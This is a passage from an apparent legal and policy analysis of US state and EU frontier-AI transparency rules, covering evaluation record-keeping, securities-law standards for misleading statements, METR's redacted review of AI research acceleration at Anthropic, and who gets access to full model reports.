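California's attorney general would start with the published report and could seek other documents through an investigation or a lawsuit. But the developer might have deleted its transcripts in July 2027 without breaking any rule in SB 53, although deleting them after an investigation had begun could be unlawful. If the model were still on sale, state officials could buy access and try the questions themselves, but they would get the version with refusal training, which declined to answer 140 of the 200.

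New York's attorney general would have the same problem. To prevent a repeat, the state's new office could try to require record-keeping under its power to consider extra reporting or publication requirements. But keeping a record is neither reporting nor publication, and a developer would point out that the legislature had just repealed this kind of duty. The office might have more success requiring developers to report their settings, attempts and excluded runs, which would capture much of the same information.

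In Illinois, the state might also have an audit report by then. The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to describe the information it reviewed, so officials might learn which test records had existed. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether 63% was the right score, and the company may forbid the auditor to copy anything. DLA Piper (2026) points out that state bodies have no explicit right to the unredacted report.

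Under the original RAISE Act, the developer would have needed to keep enough detail for someone else to set up the test. New York might still have had to go to court to get those records, and the tested model might no longer have been available. But the state could have run the same procedure on the newer model and checked whether the search tool crashed again.

### What is practical to keep

Storing an old model is fairly cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Keeping the copies secure is harder, especially helpful-only ones, and running the model years later requires compatible chips and software. A rule requiring developers to keep every tested version for ten years could easily do more harm than good.

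Tools change even if the model doesn't. By June 2028, the search tool in the virology test would find an extra year of published papers, and some might explain the failures described in the questions. The model could score higher for that reason alone. The developer could save a copy of the 2027 search index, unless the tool belongs to another company that won't allow it.

A helpful-only model's answers about virology may be useful to an attacker, so transcripts are best kept on an isolated computer where officials can read them. The risk is a poor reason to delete them, because the developer already has to protect the model that produced them.

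Cost is the weakest objection to keeping the logs. AISI limits each cyber run to 50 million tokens. At roughly four characters per token, the log of one run takes up at most about 200 megabytes, and the logs of five runs of all 71 tasks in the suite would take up at most about 71 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Labelling the files so that outsiders can understand them takes more work, but the team needs most of those labels for its own analysis.

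Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's rules on good laboratory practice require laboratories to keep the raw data needed to reconstruct a safety study's report, generally for at least two to five years. Inspectors aren't expected to repeat the animal experiments. Laboratories have to keep fragile samples only as long as the samples are good enough to evaluate.

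A replication clause for AI could work the same way. It could require a developer to keep transcripts, excluded runs, prompts, settings and grading code for a fixed period, and also the model and its tools if the developer can store them safely. Without this requirement, a company's lawyers have a reason to recommend deleting test logs early, because an embarrassing log could become evidence against the company.

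## False and misleading statements, and the lesson of securities law

Good records help an investigator show that a reported score is wrong, but they help less when the score is right and the sentence around it is misleading. The virology developer's model did score below specialists "without external tools", and complete logs would confirm it. California, New York and Illinois each have a separate rule that might apply to a sentence like this. American courts have interpreted similar wording for decades in disputes between companies and their shareholders.

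### What the three states forbid

Section 22757.12(e) of SB 53 bars any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented, or complied with, their own frontier AI frameworks.

The California Legislature didn't limit the bans to transparency reports, so they also cover blog posts and interviews. But they apply to a limited range of subjects. A false claim about election manipulation probably falls outside them, because manipulation isn't among the kinds of incident that count as catastrophic risk. A test score isn't itself a risk, but a developer that reports one in the biological-risk chapter of its system card would struggle to argue that the statement has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

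Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. An executive who sincerely calls a model harmless without having asked for the test results has acted in good faith but probably not reasonably. Legislators added this exception to answer the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 doesn't specify who must prove good faith, but the burden probably falls on the developer, since it is claiming the exception.

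The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly copied both bans and the exception almost word for word. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, calls the exception a limited "safe harbor". In all three states, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalties don't apply to them.

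None of the three enacted laws' bans on misleading statements expressly mentions omissions. A different Illinois bill, *SB3444*, would forbid a developer to make a misleading statement "or to omit a material fact" in a certification to the attorney general. The enacted laws also don't define "materially" or "misleading". State judges don't have to follow federal securities cases when they interpret a state AI law, but those cases are an obvious place to start.

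### What makes a fact material

The standard definition of "material" comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five people on TSC's ten-member board. TSC's shareholders then had to vote on selling the company's assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the voting documents left out further signs of National's control, such as National's president chairing TSC's board.

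The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. TSC's shareholders already knew about the 34% stake and the five directors, so the Court refused to declare the missing details material without a trial. The justices also worried that a lower standard would lead companies to bury shareholders in trivia for fear of liability.

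*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) deals with events that may never happen. Basic, which made materials for steel furnaces, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was talking to Combustion Engineering. Shareholders who sold after the first denial missed the higher price the buyer later paid. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the two sides agree in principle on price and structure. The Court rejected that cut-off and held that materiality depends on both the probability and the magnitude of the event. It noted that a merger can be the most important event for a small company.

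This test suits dangerous capabilities well, but it may cover too much. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people amounts to ten expected deaths. When the possible harm is that large, the expected harm stays large even at tiny probabilities, so almost any hint of danger could count as material. That would produce the flood of trivia that the Court wanted to avoid in *TSC*. A sensible limit is to ask how much the missing fact changes the probability. The virology developer's 14 crashed runs barely change it, while a second run above the danger threshold changes it a lot.

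The third case, *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), is the closest to AI testing because it concerns weak scientific evidence. Matrixx sold Zicam, a zinc-based nasal cold remedy that made up about 70% of its sales. Doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it, and some users had sued. Matrixx nevertheless forecast strong growth and called reports of a link unfounded. When investors sued, the company argued that a handful of cases couldn't be material because they weren't statistically significant.

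The Court unanimously disagreed and let the case go ahead. The justices reasoned that doctors and drug regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor might too. But they added that the mere existence of some complaints about a product isn't enough, and that a court has to look at the complaints' source, content and context.

### Opinions and silence

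Many of the important sentences in a system card are opinions. *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains when an honest opinion can mislead. Before selling shares to the public, Omnicare, a pharmacy company that served nursing homes, filed the required registration statement, in which it said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued, claiming that drug makers had paid Omnicare kickbacks.

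The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a reasonable investor assumes that the company has some fair basis for its opinion. The opinion can be misleading if the company leaves out facts about that basis that conflict with what the reader would assume. The Court gave the example of a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By contrast, if one junior lawyer has doubts and six senior colleagues approve, the company can leave out the doubts, even if the junior lawyer later proves right.

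*Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) settled what happens when a company writes nothing. A Macquarie subsidiary stored large amounts of high-sulphur fuel oil. A United Nations agency adopted a rule that would sharply limit sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, but Macquarie didn't discuss it in its filings. When the company announced in 2018 that its storage business had shrunk, its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the threat, and that its silence was therefore fraud.

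The Court ruled unanimously against the investor. Rule 10b-5(b), the main federal rule against securities fraud, forbids untrue statements and the omission of facts needed to make "the statements made" not misleading. It therefore covers half-truths, where the missing fact makes a statement misleading, but not pure omissions, even if another rule required the disclosure. The Court compared a half-truth to a child saying he had dessert when he ate a whole cake, and a pure omission to the child not mentioning it at all.

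### Three sentences from a system card

The wording of SB 53 is closer to Rule 10b-5(b) than to the unsuccessful argument in *Macquarie*, because it too depends on a "statement". Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps volunteers complete a harmless laboratory procedure, and then writes one of three things in its system card:

| In the system card | What the developer leaves out | Does a half-truth rule reach it? |
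|---|---|---|
| "We found no significant uplift" | The only study had 24 volunteers | Probably |
| "We believe the risk is low" | Some of its own staff disagreed | It depends on who disagreed and why |
| Nothing about the study | The study | No, unless another sentence implies that the list of tests is complete |

The statement "We found no significant uplift" can be technically true even when a study had little chance of detecting uplift. Suppose 6 of 12 volunteers with the model finished the procedure, compared with 3 of 12 who had a search engine. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear by chance about 40% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant. But if the model really did raise the success rate from 25% to 50%, a study of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in seven.

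Most readers would take the sentence to mean that the model doesn't help. *Matrixx* supports treating the missing figures as material despite the lack of statistical significance, and those figures would correct the sentence. The developer would rely on the good-faith exception and point out that scientists routinely use "significant" in this way. That defence might work for a researcher's mistake, but it is weaker if the team had calculated beforehand how little the study could detect. The developer would not need the defence if it had added "in a study of 24 people, which was too small to rule out a large effect".

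Under *Omnicare*, a developer that writes "We believe the risk is low" doesn't have to report every disagreement. If one new analyst objected and the rest of the biology team was satisfied, readers lose little by not being told. If the head of that team wrote a memo advising against release, the statement omits a fact that conflicts with the impression it gives. The same is true if nobody had assessed the risk. Other cases are harder, such as a risk committee that approves a release by four votes to one. The reason for the dissent probably matters more than the count, since the dissenting member may have thought the safeguards had failed or may have wanted another week of testing.

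How far *Omnicare* applies to statements about AI models is somewhat uncertain. The Court stressed that investors expect more care in a formal registration statement than in an offhand remark. A system card that a company publishes partly to meet a legal duty seems closer to the registration statement, but a chief executive's optimistic answer on a podcast may not be.

**Silence about the study.** If the card describes four other biology tests and doesn't mention the volunteer study, the attorney general would have a weak case under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The case would be stronger if the card added "our biology tests gave low scores", because readers would take "our biology tests" to mean all of them. Even a heading such as "Results of our biology assessments" might imply this, though a court might find that reading strained. A careful lawyer would therefore change the heading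 to "Selected results", so that readers would know something was left out but not what it was.

In the short transparency report from the earlier example, the statement that an outside firm "took part in the biology assessment" is a better target. The report omits that the firm defeated the safeguards, a fact that would correct the impression the statement gives. The claim that each risk was "within our limits for release" is harder to challenge, because the developer sets its own limits and the report doesn't disclose them.

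A ban on half-truths makes a short system card the safest kind, because a missing fact could make any added sentence misleading. Securities law counters this by listing what companies must disclose. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers of shares sue if a registration statement omits a material fact "required to be stated therein". In *Macquarie*, the Court cited those words as language that, unlike a ban on half-truths, makes silence unlawful.

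Like securities law, the state AI laws both require specific disclosures and prohibit false or misleading statements, so the attorney general can act against a report that lacks a required summary without proving that anything was misleading. Neither provision covers a developer's failure to mention a volunteer study outside its framework, but the EU Code's "all results" rule does.

### Shareholders and everyone else

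An investor who bought shares at $100 and sold them at $60 after the truth came out has an obvious loss and can join thousands of others in a lawsuit. Their lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so they look for cases. Someone misled about a model's ability to help with a virus usually has no such loss, at least until a disaster happens. The state laws leave enforcement to the attorney general, and they exclude falls in share value from the property damage that counts towards a catastrophe.

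The attorney general has some advantages over a shareholder. SB 53 doesn't require proof that anyone relied on the statement or lost money, so the state can act as soon as a misleading card appears. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must also show that the company intended to deceive them or was extremely reckless. Under SB 53, by contrast, the exception doesn't protect a developer that was honest but careless. This makes SB 53's standard tougher on developers, but far fewer people can enforce it. The attorney general is most likely to learn of a half-truth from an employee, and SB 53 protects risk-assessment staff who report violations.

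The more fundamental problem is that securities law judges what matters from an investor's point of view. If a company worth $500 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage to society is $1 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $500 million, or 0.1% of the company's value. A reasonable investor might ignore a risk of that size, but people living near the accident would not. A dangerous ability can even be good news for investors, since a model that finds security flaws well enough to worry a regulator may also sell well.

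Ann Lipton, a law professor, made this point more generally in 2020. She argued that employees, customers and local communities have come to depend on information that companies publish for investors, but that investors' needs determine what companies must include. She proposed a separate disclosure system for these groups. The three state laws are a small step in that direction, because their stated purpose is to inform the government and the public.

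The essay site The State of AI applies a similar criticism to AI companies. It argues that risk factors exist to warn people that they might lose money, so materiality rules assume that the worst outcome is financial. This is a fair objection to relying on securities law to inform the public, but not to borrowing the "total mix" test, because a court can apply that test to readers other than investors.

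Someone still has to choose the reader by whose judgment an omission counts as misleading. An ordinary customer would learn almost nothing from being told that a study had 24 volunteers, while a biosecurity expert would see the problem at once. Shareholders also have a definite decision to make, such as how to vote or whether to sell, but members of the public reading a system card usually don't. One workable approach would be to ask whether the missing fact could change an informed reader's view of whether the model had crossed a danger threshold or whether its safeguards worked, since the developer's own framework is supposed to answer those questions.

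### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law already applies directly to at least one frontier developer's statements about risk. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the first public step towards selling its shares on the stock market. State AI laws don't displace the duties that come with such a filing, because the requirements in SB 53 and New York's act are cumulative with those in other laws.

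The cover of a prospectus carries a standard warning that the SEC has not ruled on its accuracy or adequacy. SEC staff do review these documents and often ask for changes, but the system relies heavily on the threat of later lawsuits. Under Section 11, buyers can sue the company over a material misstatement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Liability depends on the version in force when the registration takes effect, so a company has a strong reason to correct earlier drafts.

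Anthropic's list of risks fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, about four and a half times the length of Meta's at its IPO. The worry about burying readers in detail seems to apply here, although most of the risks have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities.

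*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing also warns that the company's models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and describes the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention, and damage to its reputation and business. The State of AI had predicted that such risks would be translated into business terms. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who often writes about AI safety, complains in a detailed reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

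Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has been blunter. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, while calling the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The State of AI suggests that such remarks could expose a filing that underplayed the risk. Under *Omnicare*, though, a company needn't include every expert's estimate. Hubinger's is also public, so investors could already find it in the total mix of information. The legal danger would be greater if a senior scientist had made the same estimate in a private memo.

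The most interesting changes concern a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary safety policy. One way to meet the threshold is for AI-assisted research to double the pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought at the baseline rate. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the relevant paragraph in three versions of the filing:

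- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it said that it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It removed a line stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

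*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November 2 amendment also added third-quarter financial results. The change from "this might happen" to "this has happened" matters in law because a warning about a possible event can be a half-truth if the event has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook because its filings had described the misuse of users' data as only a possibility after a large misuse had already occurred. Anthropic's lawyers may have had that line of cases in mind, although the company may simply have learned more in the intervening week.

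A member of the public could easily have missed the determination. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the final change, states that Anthropic doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the company's expected progress. But someone who read only the card would have been more reassured than someone who read the prospectus. The prospectus itself doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

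An earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report, shows that a true sentence can come close to being misleading. In it, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. A reader who knows that the threshold is 2 would learn far more from that number than from the phrase. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards the view that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, so the phrase may have given readers the right conclusion but a wrong idea of the margin.

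It is unclear whether SB 53 covers a misleading sentence of this kind. Its ban on misstatements about a "frontier AI framework" presumably refers to the separate framework that Anthropic published to comply with the law. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy may serve some regulatory requirements but isn't designed to cover all of them. The attorney general would probably have to use the other ban, on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, and show that faster AI research is part of that subject. An investor would need to show only that the pace of research matters to the company's value, which seems much easier.

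### AI claims that regulators have already challenged

Regulators have used older laws to act against misleading claims about AI, mostly when a company exaggerated what its product could do. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI, and the two firms paid a combined $400,000. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when a test on general text had found 53%.

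These cases show that an agency can check a published score against the evidence behind it. But a misleading system card usually errs in the other direction, making a model look less capable of harm than it is. Customers don't lose money when that happens, so they have little reason to complain. The advertised figures in these cases were also badly wrong, which is easier to prove than a half-truth.

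A Texas case from September 2024 is a closer match. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarised hospital patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general considered the figure probably inaccurate and potentially deceptive. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain what any such figure in its advertising meant and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor back it up. If California's attorney general settled a case under SB 53 on similar terms, a developer that reported "no significant uplift" would have to print the number of volunteers next to that claim.

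## Who sees the full report and who checks it

A regulator can catch a misleading sentence only by comparing it with the evidence, which most readers of an evaluation report never see. Suppose the virology developer has signed the EU Code, earns more than $500 million a year and sells its model in all three states. Its 63% score then reaches different readers in very different forms:

| Reader | What they get |
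|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The score, the method, the elicitation and five random transcripts, with more on request |
| Outside evaluator working with the developer | Whatever access the two agree on, which the EU Code requires to be adequate |
| Public in the EU | A high-level description of the results, if the developer has to publish one |
| Public in the three states | A summary of the results, possibly with redactions |
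| California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, unless the company also assessed the risk of using the model internally |
| Auditor in Illinois, from 2028 | The unredacted version of anything the developer published, plus other material the audit needs |

### The AI Office's copy and the public's

Measure 7.7 of the EU Code requires the developer to give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may redact only what national security laws require it to, so it can't black out the 63% as a trade secret. Samwald and colleagues specify that the AI Office will treat the report as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. A journalist could request the report under the EU's general rules on access to documents, but those rules protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

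The extension of up to 15 business days for developers acting in good faith applies to the first report as well as to updates. The interim report must give the developer's reasons for accepting the risks and any discoveries that change systemic risk more widely, but it needn't include the test results. The AI Office could therefore read on release day that the biology risk is acceptable, and learn three weeks later that the model outscored practising virologists. The Code doesn't require the office's approval before release, so the office may not properly read even a punctual report until after customers have the model.

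Measure 10.2 requires a public summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

Publication seems necessary in some cases, because outsiders sometimes know things the AI Office doesn't. For example, a university that gets 75% from a model has a reason to raise the alarm only if it knows that the developer reported 63%. But the developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary, and could argue that publication never is because the AI Office already has everything. The Code sets no minimum beyond the high-level description.

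### Redactions and internal use in California

In California the public gets the main report, and no state official automatically gets a fuller one. State law lets the developer make redactions "necessary to protect" trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. As in New York and Illinois, the developer must explain each redaction as far as it safely can.

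If the developer blacks out the 63% and adds "biology test score removed for public safety", readers at least learn that a score exists. The attorney general could argue that hiding a single percentage isn't necessary to protect anyone, but would have to start an investigation to learn the number.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. California would learn about the stronger version that the fictional developer gave its own researchers in September only through these summaries.

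SB 53 doesn't set a minimum length for these summaries either, and it gives the office no express power to demand the assessment behind one. The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the summaries must cover. A large speedup in a company's research from using a model doesn't fit the definition unless the company can foresee it leading to a single incident with mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, so the company could probably leave it out.

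### What the AI Office can do with its copy

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce several powers in the AI Act, which it exercises through the AI Office:

- Article 91 lets it request documents and information. It can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
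- Article 93 lets it request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

To repeat the virology test, the AI Office would need the helpful-only version, which customers can't reach through the ordinary API. The phrase "other technical means" seems broad enough to cover access to it, but a developer could object that it never put that version on the market.

The office also needs a reason to investigate, and a report that covers only seven of twelve cyber evaluations wouldn't give it one. The office could easily address this by asking every developer after each filing, "Did you run any other evaluations relevant to these risks?" A false answer is much easier to punish than an omission from a long document, which the developer can always explain by claiming to have read "relevant" differently.

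### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires the developer to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. A qualified evaluator knows the risk, has experience testing models, keeps information secure and has agreed to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. None of the three state laws requires anyone other than the developer to test the model.

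Besides the exemption for similarly safe models, a developer can go ahead without outside testing if it searched early for suitable testers, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to include any available reports from these evaluators and the developer's reasons for choosing them. If the developer used no such evaluators, it has to justify that. This would be much more informative than the sentence "An outside firm took part in the biology assessment", because the AI Office should get the firm's own account of how it defeated the safeguards in two days.

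However, the duty to include the evaluators' reports applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If an evaluator's contract lets the developer redact the findings, the AI Office may receive only the redacted version and have to request the rest under Article 91. If the evaluator gave its findings by phone, there is no report to include. What the AI Office receives therefore depends heavily on the contract between the evaluator and the developer, which is why evaluators' own standards, such as AEF-1, cover access and redactions.

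### Does the Illinois audit test the truth?

From January 1, 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which rewrote the whole bill in May, sets out the terms. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.

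The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. The amendment exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. However, no provision requires a company to provide one.

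This appears to be an audit of procedure. If the developer's framework promises a virology test for every new model, an auditor can confirm that the company kept its promise by finding the test plan, the slide with "63%" on it and the risk committee's minutes. The auditor could do this without opening a transcript, and so would never learn about the 14 crashed runs.

But the audit covers compliance with all of Section 10 of the act, including its ban on materially false or misleading statements. To check this properly, an auditor has to compare the company's public claims with its internal records. In the original virology example, the auditor would compare the published sentence about scoring "below specialist virologists" with the slide, and could then report the sentence as a material deviation.

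Many auditors will probably avoid judging whether a sentence is misleading, because that is partly a legal question and confirming that a committee met is safer. The agency could encourage the broader reading, though the amendment doesn't clearly empower it to impose one. Even under that reading, the auditor would check only whether the company honestly reported the results it had, with no duty to repeat a test or question the answer key.

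### METR at Anthropic

METR has had much deeper access to a frontier developer than any of these laws guarantee. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

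Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, computing data and forecasts. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. The scores for these models matter because a model can help with research inside a company long before the public hears of it, if the public ever does.

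METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

Readers can examine only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was able to publish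 a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe.

The main evidence left is an index that combines many benchmark scores. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2, which is inside most of these ranges, so a reader with only the published numbers couldn't be confident which side of the threshold the company was on. METR based its judgement of "around twice" partly on the hidden evidence, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on that judgement more than would be ideal.

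Some readers were less cautious, including Cotra (2026), who concluded from the public version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in its prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After Cotra's post, Anthropic announced in the amended prospectus of November 10 that it had met the threshold, so METR's public version was of some use to a well-informed reader.

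### The private version of the August report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said "less than a factor of 2", and the private figures behind that claim implied 1.97. The private version also contained a sentence missing from the public one: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa, who quotes the sentence, adds that Anthropic thought its central estimate more likely to be too high than too low, which partly defends the public wording. But it is hard to see what trade secret the omitted sentence contained, and including it would have changed many readers' understanding of the report.

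In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could have concluded that the risks were low, but they would have had little reason to suspect that the models might have crossed the threshold.

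### How independent was the checker?

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions. A METR team member was in job talks with Anthropic during the November assessment but declined the offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

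Anthropic still had considerable control. Midway through the project, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR pointed out that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Even an honest evaluator in that position may describe a bad redaction a little more gently than someone with no access to lose.

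The terms also vary between reviews. For a lighter review in October, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their own conclusions. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI withheld nothing important to the conclusions except what METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) points out. Heavy redaction is therefore not inevitable. It seems to have happened in November because the evidence about risk also showed how to build better models.

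The most valuable term in the November agreement may be METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers would have seen a benchmark analysis with wide margins and no sign that the evaluators had stronger evidence. A regulator could require this term in every evaluation contract with almost no burden on developers.

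### How much should stay confidential?

Confidentiality does seem to make companies more candid, and the August report is decent evidence for this. Anthropic's researchers included an uncomfortable possibility in the private version that they might have left out of both versions if they had known every sentence would become public. The AI Office's confidential Model Report has the same advantage.

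A developer that is candid in private still shouldn't publish a rosier version. The AI Office will hold both the full Model Report and any published summary, so it can check whether the summary is more reassuring than the original. It can do this by reading the two carefully, without access to the model or any technical staff. In California, nobody in government automatically holds both texts.

Security is a good reason to limit the number of copies. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier this year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up its credits. In May, they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An office that stores Model Reports from every leading developer would be a more attractive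 target than METR. This risk supports using secure channels and reading on the premises, at least for training methods and attack details, but it is a poor reason to withhold test scores.

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is harder to judge because they serve both safety and its commercial interests. If other developers learned how to speed up their research, AI might progress faster than anyone can make it safe, and those developers would also become stronger competitors. Anthropic may sincerely hold both concerns, but it decided alone what to redact, and an outsider can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

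On December 4, 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". This refusal is harder to defend than the redactions because a committee can take evidence in private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

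Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access as the solution to this conflict. The company can't publish everything, so evaluators examine the full material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. In November, the public received the conclusions but little of the evidence.

Readers lose more by not seeing the full evidence when the science is less settled. If an evaluator re-marked the virology test and confirmed the 63%, readers would lose little by not seeing the transcripts, because most experts agree on how to mark such a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might escape human control, and argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Estimates of the pace of AI research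 are also unsettled. METR's own analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and other researchers can't help narrow that range without the data.

If a company really can't publish the data, a second evaluator could examine the same evidence and write its own report without seeing the first. Both teams could still make the same mistake, and both would depend on the company for access. But if they disagreed, readers would know how much the conclusion depended on who interpreted the evidence.

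## What developers have filed and published since 2025

Developers file their Model Reports with the AI Office confidentially, so outsiders can't check them against the EU Code. Outsiders can examine system cards, frameworks, complaints and a few studies. These make it fairly clear what large developers disclose under the new rules, but much less clear what they leave out.

### What companies had already promised by mid-2025

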